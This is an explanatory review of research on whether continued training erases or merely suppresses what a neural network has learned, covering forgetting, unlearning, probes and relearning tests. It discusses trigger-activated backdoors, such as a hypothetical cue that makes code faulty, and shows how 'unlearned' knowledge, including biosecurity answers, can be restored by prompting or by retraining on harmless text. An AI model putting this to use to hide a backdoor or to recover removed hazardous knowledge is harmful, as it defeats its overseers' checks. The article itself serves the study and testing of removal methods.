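# Does Continued Training on Changed Data Remove What a Network Has Already Learned?

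## What would it mean for further training to remove something a network has learned?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running examples through the network and making small adjustments until the outputs fit. Continued training makes further adjustments to an existing network after the data or the goal has changed. Developers do this routinely, for example to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that continued training disturbs earlier learning, which often stops showing in the network's outputs. They have had reason to doubt for just as long that this learning has left the weights.

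Learned structure here means whatever training has built into the weights. It may be a feature (a pattern in the input that the network detects), a circuit (a group of weights that together carry out one operation), a stored fact, or a tendency to behave in a certain way.

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every candidate for the next one. The loss is a number for how badly it does this: at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text at hand. Gradient descent works out, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight moved a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

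w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Modern methods refine this rule, but Hinton and Plaut (1987) applied the same basic version to a network of 120 units in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. L is computed only on the text in the current batch. Once a kind of text drops out of the data, no term in the formula refers to it, and nothing in the rule specifically protects or deletes what the network learned from it.

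The developer periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can study the network as it was at that point or restart training from there.

### The stages of a training run

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts the next token across a large, varied body of text, mostly from the web. For one openly released model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.

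Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining. The data lean towards code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions, with some general text. The amount of data varies a good deal. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports midtraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, twelve times the figure for Olmo 3, and most of those tokens are long written-out reasoning.

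In this phase, the data usually improve while the learning rate falls from its pretraining level to nearly zero, as *ReMiT* (2026) explains. The fall is called annealing, and some developers use that word for the whole stage. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common schedule in which the learning rate rises linearly during a short warm-up, stays at its peak for most of the run, and then decays. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the rate is lowered because large steps risk instability once the weights are near a good solution. More important here, data introduced during annealing have less and less power to change the weights because the steps are shrinking.

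The model then goes through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the updates make highly rated answers more likely. Many developers add a stage between these two that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with all of these stages and a release of checkpoints from each.

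### Why a developer would ask

Suppose a developer examines a model's checkpoints during pretraining and finds an unwanted behavior. The model answers in French whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, whatever the language of the prompt. It learned this from some cluster of web pages.

One remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the habit formed and rerun training without those pages, which guarantees a network that never learned the habit. However, the developer has to repeat all the computing done since that checkpoint. In a run the size of Olmo 3's, if a habit formed early and was discovered only at the end of pretraining, this would mean repeating most of 5.9 trillion tokens of training, a total about 59 times the size of midtraining. A remedy that takes less computing is to keep the network and change the rest of the run. For instance, the developer could change the data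 mixture (the proportions of different kinds of text) so that only English remains, add an objective that penalises French answers, or hold the learning rate high for longer so that the new data have more effect.

Further training is a good enough remedy if it deletes the learned structure, or if it does not matter that the structure is still there. A leftover habit of lapsing into French is fairly harmless. But if the network had learned to insert faults into code in response to a cue, the developer would want to know whether further training had deleted the structure or left it in place.

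### Three grades of removal

In the weakest sense of removal, the behaviour is absent in tests. After a period of English-only training, the developer sends the model thousands of prompts, and every answer comes back in English. This is easy to check, but it covers only the prompts someone thought to try. It can therefore miss a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only on a particular cue. If the developer does not know the phrase that triggers answers in French, the tests can miss the behaviour even when it is fully intact.

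A stricter sense of removal requires that the representation be absent too. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something about its input. A model that always answers in English might still register the phrase internally, or still understand a French sentence. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal activity as input, to recover the information. If the probe succeeds, that is good evidence that something remains, but a failure is weaker evidence of removal because the information may be in a form the probe cannot detect.

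The strictest grade requires the network to be indistinguishable from a never-exposed control, a comparison network trained in the same way but without the French pages. The two should match in their outputs and internal activity, and should need about the same amount of training to learn the habit if someone now teaches it to them. Only this grade should be called erasure. The result should be called suppression if the behaviour has stopped in the cases tested but the structure that produced it is still in the network.

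An experiment close to the example, though without a cue, shows that one grade of removal can occur without another. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of about 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then continued training on English alone. They tested behaviour by letting the model write freely and counting the French sentences. They tested representation by comparing the model's internal activity on a proper French sentence with its activity on the same sentence with the words shuffled; if the two look alike, the model no longer encodes what the sentence means. Finally, they put French back into the data and compared how quickly the model recovered it with how quickly a model that had seen only English learned it.

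French disappeared from the output well before step 100 of English-only training. At step 100 the representation of French was still largely in place, and French came back almost at once when the bilingual data returned. Recovery from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later took nearly as long as the English-only model took to learn French for the first time. A developer who looked only at the output would have concluded at both points that French had been removed, and would have been badly wrong at step 100.

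The English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights, presumably because the two languages have a lot in common. If Luo and colleagues had compared their model only with the random network, they might have mistaken the benefit of knowing English for a remnant of French.

### Two old results that point in opposite directions

The belief that new training wipes out old learning goes back to McCloskey and Cohen, who taught a small network to add in 1989. French (1999) reports their results in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of this work. The network first mastered the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. It then trained on 17 sums that involve a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% by the tenth round, and to zero by the fifteenth.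 People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic interference, and Ratcliff found it in other networks and tasks at about the same time. The usual explanation is that all the sums share the same weights, so a change that improves the answer to one sum can worsen the answer to another.

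Both studies measured forgetting by the network's answers, so they established the lowest grade of removal described above but did not show whether the other two occurred.

Two years earlier, Hinton and Plaut had published a result that suggests a different picture. They taught a network 100 associations between random strings of ten bits until it knew them perfectly. They then trained it on only 5 new associations, and its recall of the old ones got worse. When they retrained it on some of the original associations, the ones they left out at first improved almost as much as the ones they included, even when they included only 10 of the 100. Because the strings were random, the network could not have worked out the missing associations from the others.

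Their explanation is that each association is spread over many weights. Retraining one association pushes all those weights back towards their old values, which also helps the others. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of this effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer, after random noise had been added to its weights. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a small step that corrects one old association helps any other, on average, a quarter as much as a step aimed directly at it. Retraining 50 of 100 associations therefore gives each neglected one 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of help, and each retrained one 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. The ratio is about 0.94 at the start of retraining and falls as retraining continues. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, later proved that this kind of recovery follows necessarily from distributed storage. They compared it to a person who relearns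 a few words of a forgotten language and finds others coming back.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a network can get every old question wrong while its weights remain close to values that would give the right answers. The disturbances also differed in size. Hinton and Plaut used 5 new associations and 100 old ones, whereas the old and new sets in the addition experiment were the same size. The calculation also treats the damage as random noise, but damage from long training towards a new goal may not resemble random noise.

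Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, combined the two lines of work. They rebuilt the addition network, trained it on the ones and then on the twos, and confirmed that its performance on the ones collapsed. Then they trained it on the ones again, along with new sums involving a three. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes through the problems, and to 97.5% in five.

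Those figures are weak evidence that the network retained anything about the ones, because over the same five passes it did about as well on the threes, which it was seeing for the first time. The longer comparison is better evidence. Over 25 passes the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, though the two sets were equally hard in a separate run that trained on both from the start. The network had retained a modest amount about the ones, and we could not tell how much without the threes as a comparison.

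How the old data left the mixture also mattered. When Hetherington and Seidenberg phased out the ones sums gradually while bringing in harder sums, the network still got 91% of the ones sums right 35 passes after it had last trained on any. The developer with the French problem may therefore preserve the habit better by tapering off the offending pages than by dropping them all at once.

*Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, records that all the speakers measured forgetting by how long a network took to relearn the "erased" material. The method comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who used it on human memory in 1885. It did not establish that learned material survives further training. French's 1999 review notes that networks often relearned quickly, but that later work had found cases where they did not.

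The modern version of the question concerns capabilities in language models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning might delete an unwanted capability, cover it with a small transformation they called a wrapper, or strengthen another capability in its place. In small models with artificial tasks, they mostly found wrappers. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old capability, as could a few steps of training on the old kind of data. They deliberately used learning rates typical of fine-tuning, which are often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. Midtraining starts from the pretraining rate, so a developer who changes the data at that point takes much larger steps than they studied.

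## How can removal be told apart from suppression?

Researchers look for leftover structure by prompting the network and reading its output, examining its internal activity, or retraining it briefly to see what comes back. Any of these tests can miss structure that is there or seem to find structure that the network does not have.

### Behavioural tests

Most evaluations use generic prompts, such as a standard set of questions. A stricter test recreates the context in which the network learned the behaviour. For the model that lapses into French, the prompts would resemble the original web pages and include the phrase that triggers the French.

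Whether a model appears to have lost a fact can depend on the context in the prompt. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, took a language model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and trained it to forget ten of them. The model no longer named these authors when asked for the full name of an author born in a certain city on a certain date. But when the prompt also included the opening words of the answer, up to the name, the model produced the right name about 90% of the time, so unlearning had mostly stopped it from starting the answer.

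A hint in the question can have a similar effect. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, added an instruction to focus on certain keywords, without changing the weights. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this brought back 31% of the lost answers about the Harry Potter books, 51% of those about news stories and 54% of those on a multiple-choice test about biosecurity. These figures probably overstate what the models retained, because the researchers tried various combinations of keywords, and a model that had never learned the answers would also get some right by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. Testing such a model with the same prompts would show how many.

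### Probes and internal similarity

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network small enough to show where a silenced feature goes. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. For one feature, B, the reconstruction is

output = max(0, s + b)

where s is a score that rises when B is present and b is a constant called the bias. They trained the network to keep this output small, and it ended up near zero whether or not B was there. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the output is higher for a random input with B than for one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The silenced network scored 0.505. Putting back the old value of b, and changing nothing else, raised the score to 0.815.

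In that experiment they had frozen the weights that encode the input, so the representation of B was bound to survive. When they let those weights train as fast as the rest, restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe, which can only weight and add up the internal activity, scored 0.511, against 0.867 with the weights frozen. More flexible probes still found traces of B, so it had not been completely erased.

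Another repair produced a false recovery. It replaced the threshold with the absolute value of s + b, which raised the output for B. However, this network represents another feature, A, in the opposite direction to B, so an input with only A gives a strongly negative score, which the absolute value turns into a large output. AUROC dropped to 0.159, far worse than guessing. The repair would have passed a test that used only inputs containing B.

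Probes can also detect too much, because a probe is itself trained and may learn to use information that the network never uses. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class each time. Such a network never gives the missing class as its answer. Yet linear probes trained on the networks' internal activity recognised, on average, 80% of the test photographs of that class. Presumably the features that distinguish the other nine classes also help to identify the tenth.

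Networks that had learned all ten classes and then trained further on only nine averaged 93%, 13 points above the never-exposed controls. Only that difference is evidence that the networks kept something from their earlier training, though without the controls, 93% would look like almost complete retention.

Researchers can compare internal activity directly instead of training a probe, as Luo and colleagues did with proper and shuffled French sentences. In a separate experiment with an artificial grammar, they found that output using deleted rules fell quickly while measures of the representation changed slowly. Similarity scores also need a control, because general abilities that a never-exposed network would share may explain why a network's activity looks much as it did before the data changed.

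### Relearning and the savings measure

A relearning test asks whether earlier training makes it quicker to learn the same thing again. The usual measure is

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn from scratch)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model from the French example needs 40 steps to regain its habit after English-only training, and a network with random weights needs 10,000 steps to learn it. Savings are then 1 − 40/10,000, or 99.6%. If a never-exposed control learns the habit in 50 steps, savings measured against that control are 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

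The two figures differ so much because the random network must also learn the language, which the control already knows. The control should also go through the later English-only training, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rates, since that training may make a network learn faster or slower. Savings can be negative. If the model needed 60 steps and the control 50, the figure would be −20%.

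Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied this logic to single facts. The experiment used 576 invented facts and a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned the correct answer for some facts and received a wrong answer for others. For a third group, the training text mentioned the same names and possible answers but never linked them. The model then trained on about 3,000 new facts with none of the old ones mixed in, and Zhou retrained it on each old fact separately.

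The model relearned facts it had once known faster than it learned facts whose parts it had merely seen. A rougher calculation, which used facts the model had never seen for comparison, put the reduction in updates at about 18%. Facts trained with a wrong answer showed no advantage over those whose parts the model had merely seen, so the faster relearning came from something about the correct link that had survived, rather than from practice at answering the question.

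The forgetting was only partial, though. When relearning began, the model still gave correct answers about one and a half times higher odds for facts it had learned than for facts it had merely seen. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start, but we can't tell from this experiment how much survives when a fact has disappeared from the output completely.

### Recovery in networks that never learned the class

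Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could regain a missing class without seeing any pictures of it. Their method generates random patterns of internal activity, selects those the network classifies with least confidence, and labels them as the missing class. It then retrains only the final layer on these and on confidently classified patterns, and tests the network on real photographs.

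This method also worked on controls that had never been exposed to the class, so recovery alone is not evidence of suppression. The table gives the controls' average accuracy on the missing class after retraining, for three network designs and three image collections. Before retraining, every control scored 0%. The last column shows results for an older method that uses five real pictures of the class.

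| Network | Images | No real pictures | Five real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 10.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 46.7% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 69.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | TinyImageNet | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Swin-T | CIFAR-10 | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| Swin-T | CIFAR-100 | 28.8% | 72.0% |
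| Swin-T | TinyImageNet | 78.2% | 87.0% |

The 84.6% for ViT-B/16 is close to the 88% reached by networks that had trained on the class normally, possibly because developers often start such networks from weights trained on a much larger image collection, which may have included the class. A control counts as never-exposed only if the material was absent from all of its training, including any pretraining.

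Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the control's relearning score from the network's score for the same class, and call the difference ΔRS. The relearning score runs from 0 to 1 and combines recovery of the missing class with preserved accuracy on the others. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 controls average about 0.48, a score that would look like substantial recovery without a control for comparison. Only a positive ΔRS suggests that the network kept something specific to the class.

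For some unlearning methods the difference is large. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate an incompetent model on the unwanted class, accuracy on that class returned to an average of 96%, against 32.7% for the controls. Networks that were only trained further on the other nine classes recovered to 32.0%, so on average this test detected nothing left in them. Yet probes of the same networks scored 93% against 80%, though the probes had the advantage of labelled photographs of the missing class. Most likely, further training left some trace that the weaker test could not detect.

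### Retraining on data that do not contain the answer

If a network can produce lost material after retraining on it, the network may have retained the material or learned it afresh. Retraining on harmless text that does not contain the answer avoids this problem. If the model then gives the answer, the answer must have been in the weights already.

Yoon and colleagues retrained their model on two harmless sets. One asked other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. To measure likeness of form, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

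similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23. The model then produced the following shares of the forgotten names.

| Retraining steps | Same authors, other questions | Different authors, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
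| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A never-exposed control stayed at 0% on both sets throughout, which rules out the kind of false alarm Dehghani and colleagues found. The gap between the columns is striking because many questions about the same authors contained the names the model had stopped giving. With only ten forgotten authors, one name moves the rate by about ten points, so the dip from 80% to 70% means little.

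Their explanation is that unlearning had suppressed the stock wording of the answers more than the names. Training on questions of the same form restored the wording, and the names came back with it. This fits the earlier finding that the model could still complete a sentence when given the beginning, though it no longer produced that beginning itself. It also fits the distinction *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) draws between a loss of access that all the old facts share and a slower erosion of each fact.

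In a further experiment, Yoon and colleagues kept the sentences of a passage from a biochemistry review but replaced the key terms with words such as "viaducts" and "kayaks". After unlearning, about 24 steps of training on this nonsense almost completely restored the model's answers about the original passage. Nonsense questions in the form of the test questions had a much weaker effect, so the recovery depended on resemblance to the text the model had unlearned.

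When they instead rephrased the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, neither the same-form questions nor supplying the start of the answer brought the names back after 50 steps of unlearning. This is stronger evidence of removal than a failure to answer the original question, but weaker than a match with a never-exposed control on every test.

### Relearning attempts that are too weak

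A developer who retrained the network only on the questions about the same authors would have seen no names in 47 steps and might have declared them erased. The same network recovered 80% of the names when retrained on data in a different form.

Measured recovery also depends on the amount of retraining and on when the measurement is taken. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had suggested that models recover more when the retraining data are closer in topic to the material they were trained to forget. It measured recovery after one pass through each retraining set, but the sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score at any step, because recovery can peak and then decline. Most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler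 text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

A repair may also restore too little of the network to show how much learning remains. In a deeper version of the network that Samanta and colleagues studied, restoring only the bias raised AUROC to just 0.538, which would suggest that almost nothing was left. Restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688, still below the 0.787 from before suppression.

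### What a claim of erasure would have to show

A convincing claim of removal needs several controls never trained on the data in question, each started from a different random seed, because networks with the same training history also differ. Zhou set in advance how closely two models' outputs had to match to count as equivalent, but models that differed only in their seeds were further apart than this threshold. The spread among the controls is a better guide to where to set it.

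The network should fall within that spread on generic prompts and in the original context, and under both linear and flexible probes. Its relearning time should also fall within the spread. The relearning tests should cover both the lost material and harmless data of the same form, at several learning rates, with scores recorded throughout. The network must also still work. One of Zhou's training recipes brought learned and unlearned facts almost level, but only by pushing both down to chance and wrecking the model's general ability to predict text.

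The same tests should also detect the structure in a network known to have kept it. Otherwise a negative result may mean only that the tests are weak.

Training the controls is the expensive part. Zhou reduced the expense by inventing facts and training copies of one existing model, teaching each fact to one copy and withholding it from another. Models trained on filtered data can sometimes serve as controls for knowledge that developers chose to exclude. But if a large model picked up a habit by accident, producing a control would mean rerunning the model's training, which continued training was meant to avoid.

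## What does training on new data do to structure the data no longer needs?

A developer without a control model that was never trained on the old data has to rely partly on understanding how gradient descent affects old structure. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the new examples. It also mostly stops changing weights once that loss is low, even if the old structure remains.

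### What a weight's update depends on

Take a weight w that passes activity from one unit to another. On a given example, its gradient is the product of two numbers:

∂L/∂w = x · δ

Here x is the activity of the sending unit, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving unit's input. If either is zero, the example does not change the weight.

In the French example, suppose some units are active only when the trigger phrase appears. If the English-only text never contains the phrase, x is zero for every weight leading out of these units. Training on that text then changes those weights only through weight decay, which slowly shrinks all weights. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) proved a version of this in *Heads collapse, features stay* for classifiers that already fit their new data. In these classifiers, any part of an old class's representation that lies outside the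 directions the new classes use either stays fixed or shrinks only through weight decay.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a network with two linear layers, where the lower layer turns an input into features and the upper layer turns the features into an answer. It shows that training changes the features only along the directions that the new inputs span and leaves them exactly as they were in every perpendicular direction.

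The network can still get worse on inputs it did not train on, because the upper layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of adapting image classifiers on ten collections of images. Training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on images like the new data and 59% on images of a different kind. Training only the final layer gave 83% and 66%. So a network can do worse on an old kind of input even when its features for that input have hardly changed.

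Units that are active on both old and new text keep changing, and Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of old representations to these changes.

The error signal δ can also fade as training succeeds. At the output layer, δ for any token other than the correct one equals the probability the model gives that token. Training pushes down strongly on a French word with a probability of 0.3, but at 0.001 the push is 300 times weaker. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports this effect in a small model of fact recall, where the output weights for old answers barely changed because the model soon stopped giving those answers any probability in reply to new questions. Once training has suppressed the old outputs, much of the signal that might have erased the structure behind them is gone.

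### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a network's tendency to answer in French is

output = a·h + b·g

where h is 1 when the trigger phrase is present and a is the strength of the learned habit. The other feature, g, is something unrelated that happens to be present throughout the new data, such as a style of formatting. At the start a = 1 and b = 0, so the phrase alone produces French.

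In every new example h = 1, g = 3 and the target is 0. The squared error is (a + 3b)², and its gradients are

∂L/∂a = 2(a + 3b) · 1

∂L/∂b = 2(a + 3b) · 3

At every step b moves three times as far as a, because g is three times as large as h. When a has fallen by t, b has fallen by 3t, so the output is (1 − t) − 9t = 1 − 10t. This reaches zero at t = 0.1, where a = 0.9 and b = −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, training goes as follows.

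| Step | a | b | Output on new data (g = 3) | Output when g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.980 | −0.060 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.108 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.911 | −0.268 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| End | 0.900 | −0.300 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The network now fits the new data perfectly, but 90% of the old weight remains. If the phrase appears in a text without the formatting, g is 0 and the output is 0.9, almost as high as before the extra training.

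Setting both weights to zero would have fitted the new data equally well, but gradient descent did not do so because another solution was closer to the starting weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses the general rule that when many settings of a linear model fit the new data perfectly, gradient descent on squared error ends at the one nearest to the starting weights. Here, (0.9, −0.3) is about 0.32 from the start, while (0, 0) is 1 away.

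When g = 0 in all the new data, the gradient for b is always zero, so training cannot use b to reduce the error. The error is a², and a shrinks toward zero by 2% at each step, so this time training erases the structure. The output also falls more slowly, taking 228 steps to drop below 1% of its starting value, compared with 21 steps when g was available to cancel it.

The outcome therefore depends on what else in the network can do the cancelling. If g has the same value in all the new examples, a ends at g²/(1 + g²), which is 0.5 for g = 1 and 0.99 for g = 10. Several weaker features can also do the cancelling together. With 1,000 of them, each as strong as h, a ends at 1000/1001. A large language model has many features active on any piece of text, which favours cancelling over erasure.

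However, a feature can only do this if it reliably accompanies the old structure in the new data. If some examples have g = 3 and others have g = 0, the only solution that fits both is a = 0 and b = 0. Training then eventually erases the habit, though slowly if examples without g are rare. A developer who wants erasure should include the trigger phrase in the new data, with English answers, in contexts that have as little else in common as possible.

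The figures depend on the training method. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, rescales the steps so that a and b would move equally far, and a would end at about 0.75. In a real network, h and g also change, because training also updates the weights that compute them. How much they change depends partly on how the network was set up before pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) found four regimes of fine-tuning, which differ in how far the network reuses its old features and how far it can learn new ones.

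### Cancelling in language models

Training that makes a language model less toxic seems to work largely by cancelling. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024) studied four models with up to 8 billion weights, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.496 to 0.241, and the scores of the other three models fell by similar or larger amounts.

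Each neuron examined by Yang and colleagues adds a vector to the model's internal activity, scaled by how active the neuron is. DPO barely changed the directions of these vectors. The cosine similarity between each vector before and after was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers then set the 256 neurons whose vectors best matched toxicity, in the original model, to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small shifts in activity across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half the neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more, and toxicity fell because the decreases outweighed the increases.

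DPO penalises a model for departing from its original outputs, and Yang and colleagues think this is why the vectors changed so little. Training without such a penalty might dismantle more of the old structure. They did not retrain the models to see how fast toxicity came back, so the only evidence that the old structure survived comes from the network's internals.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* shows that a single shift can also hide many facts at once. In its main experiment, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) learned facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's from the other half. The model then trained on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Questions about old and new people have the same form, so an update that favours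 B's half for the new people favours it for everyone.

Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although no facts about group A had been added back to the data, and later declined slowly. When the researchers subtracted the average change in output scores across group A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

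The recovery depends on a normalisation step that keeps the overall size of the internal activity fixed, so a large shared shift leaves little of that activity to distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. When the new answers came from both halves, there was no shared shift, and the loss was gradual, without a collapse.

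In the same paper, the researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a real language model, using facts it could already recall. Training on new facts again lowered recall of the old ones. The researchers then removed the largest single component of the total change in each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size restored none. This is strong evidence of suppression, because the edit added no information about the old facts. The slow decline remained, however, and the researchers treat it as real loss.

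### Wrappers over old capabilities

Jain and colleagues had found an earlier example of this masking, the wrapper, in networks simple enough to take apart.

They began with transformers whose mechanism they knew exactly, because a tool called Tracr had compiled a short program into the weights. The program counted how often the letter a occurred in a string. They then trained the transformers to count the letter b. In some versions of the new data, the count of b always exceeded the count of a by a fixed amount, so a transformer could get the right answer by counting a and adding that amount. This shortcut had much the same role as g in the two-weight example.

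When the shortcut was always present and the learning rate was 0.001, the network answered correctly on 94% of strings where the shortcut held and 2% of strings where it did not. It had learned to adjust the old count. In networks trained with the shortcut, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy at counting *a* by over 60%.

Without the shortcut, the result depended on the learning rate. At 0.01, the network learned to attend to b but kept attending to a, and a little retraining revived the old capability. Training at 0.1 badly damaged the old mechanism, and retraining at 0.001 did not revive it. This is a rather weak test of relearning, because the learning rate was a hundred times smaller than the one that did the damage, but it is the clearest sign of deletion in the experiments. With the shortcut, the network still attended to a even after training at 0.1.

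The next networks learned their capabilities from data. Each had about 3 million weights and trained on strings from an artificial grammar, each starting with a command, such as to count a. Jain and colleagues then trained the networks to count b, at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. When the data contained the shortcut and the learning rate was the lower one, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a but reduced accuracy on b. Probes could usually still recover the count of a from the internal activity. They did noticeably worse only when the learning rate was higher and the network had rarely counted b in pretraining.

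The relearning test, called reverse fine-tuning, trained the networks to count a again. A comparison network that had learned to count b but never a needed about 4,500 steps. Networks that had often counted b in pretraining regained the old skill in 100 to 1,000 steps, 78% to 98% fewer than the comparison network. Those that had rarely counted b in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps, only 33% fewer. The evidence that the old capability survives is therefore much stronger for the networks that had often counted b.

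Training the network to give wrong answers to the old question did not noticeably slow relearning. In another variant, pretraining included several commands for the same counting task, and the later training on b used only one of them. The network could no longer count a on that command. It still counted a without errors on the commands missing from the new data, as long as b had been common enough in pretraining. These commands resemble the input with g = 0, where nothing cancels the old weight.

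The last experiment used language models with 91 million weights that wrote children's stories from prompts. Jain and colleagues tried three ways of training plot twists out of the models, then retrained each model on stories with twists. The control model had never seen a twist before this retraining. The table shows how often models trained at the higher of two rates included a twist when the prompt asked for one.

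| How they trained out twists | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed stories with twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Also requested twists in stories without them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Also labelled foreshadowing as a twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After the stories were removed from the data, the model still wrote twists 44% of the time. This fits the gradient argument, because the new data contained no requests for twists. When the new data paired requests for twists with stories that had none, the rate fell to 12%, the same as the control's. After 30 steps of retraining, however, the model wrote twists 56% of the time and the control 31%.

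Nearly all these percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each was probably measured on about 16 stories, and a single percentage means little. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps the retrained models reached a lower loss than the control ever did.

### Evidence of larger changes

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, questioned how widely such findings apply, because earlier circuit studies had mostly used general training data or tasks the model could already do. They chose five types of math problem on which Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, did badly. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300,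 and from 16% to 92% on number sequences.

They treated the model as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. To score an edge, they altered the problem, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and multiplied the resulting change in activity by how sensitive the loss was to that activity. The top 5% of edges formed each circuit. By their measure, these circuits reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance, and usually more than 80%.

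During training, the circuits gained and lost many edges, mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers barely changed. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, but training all the weights gave similar results. Two other models also gave similar results. The largest of the three models, with 6.7 billion weights, changed the most.

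A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so the ratio of edges to nodes is less informative than it looks. But the changed edges seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most, accuracy on the addition and subtraction task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random.

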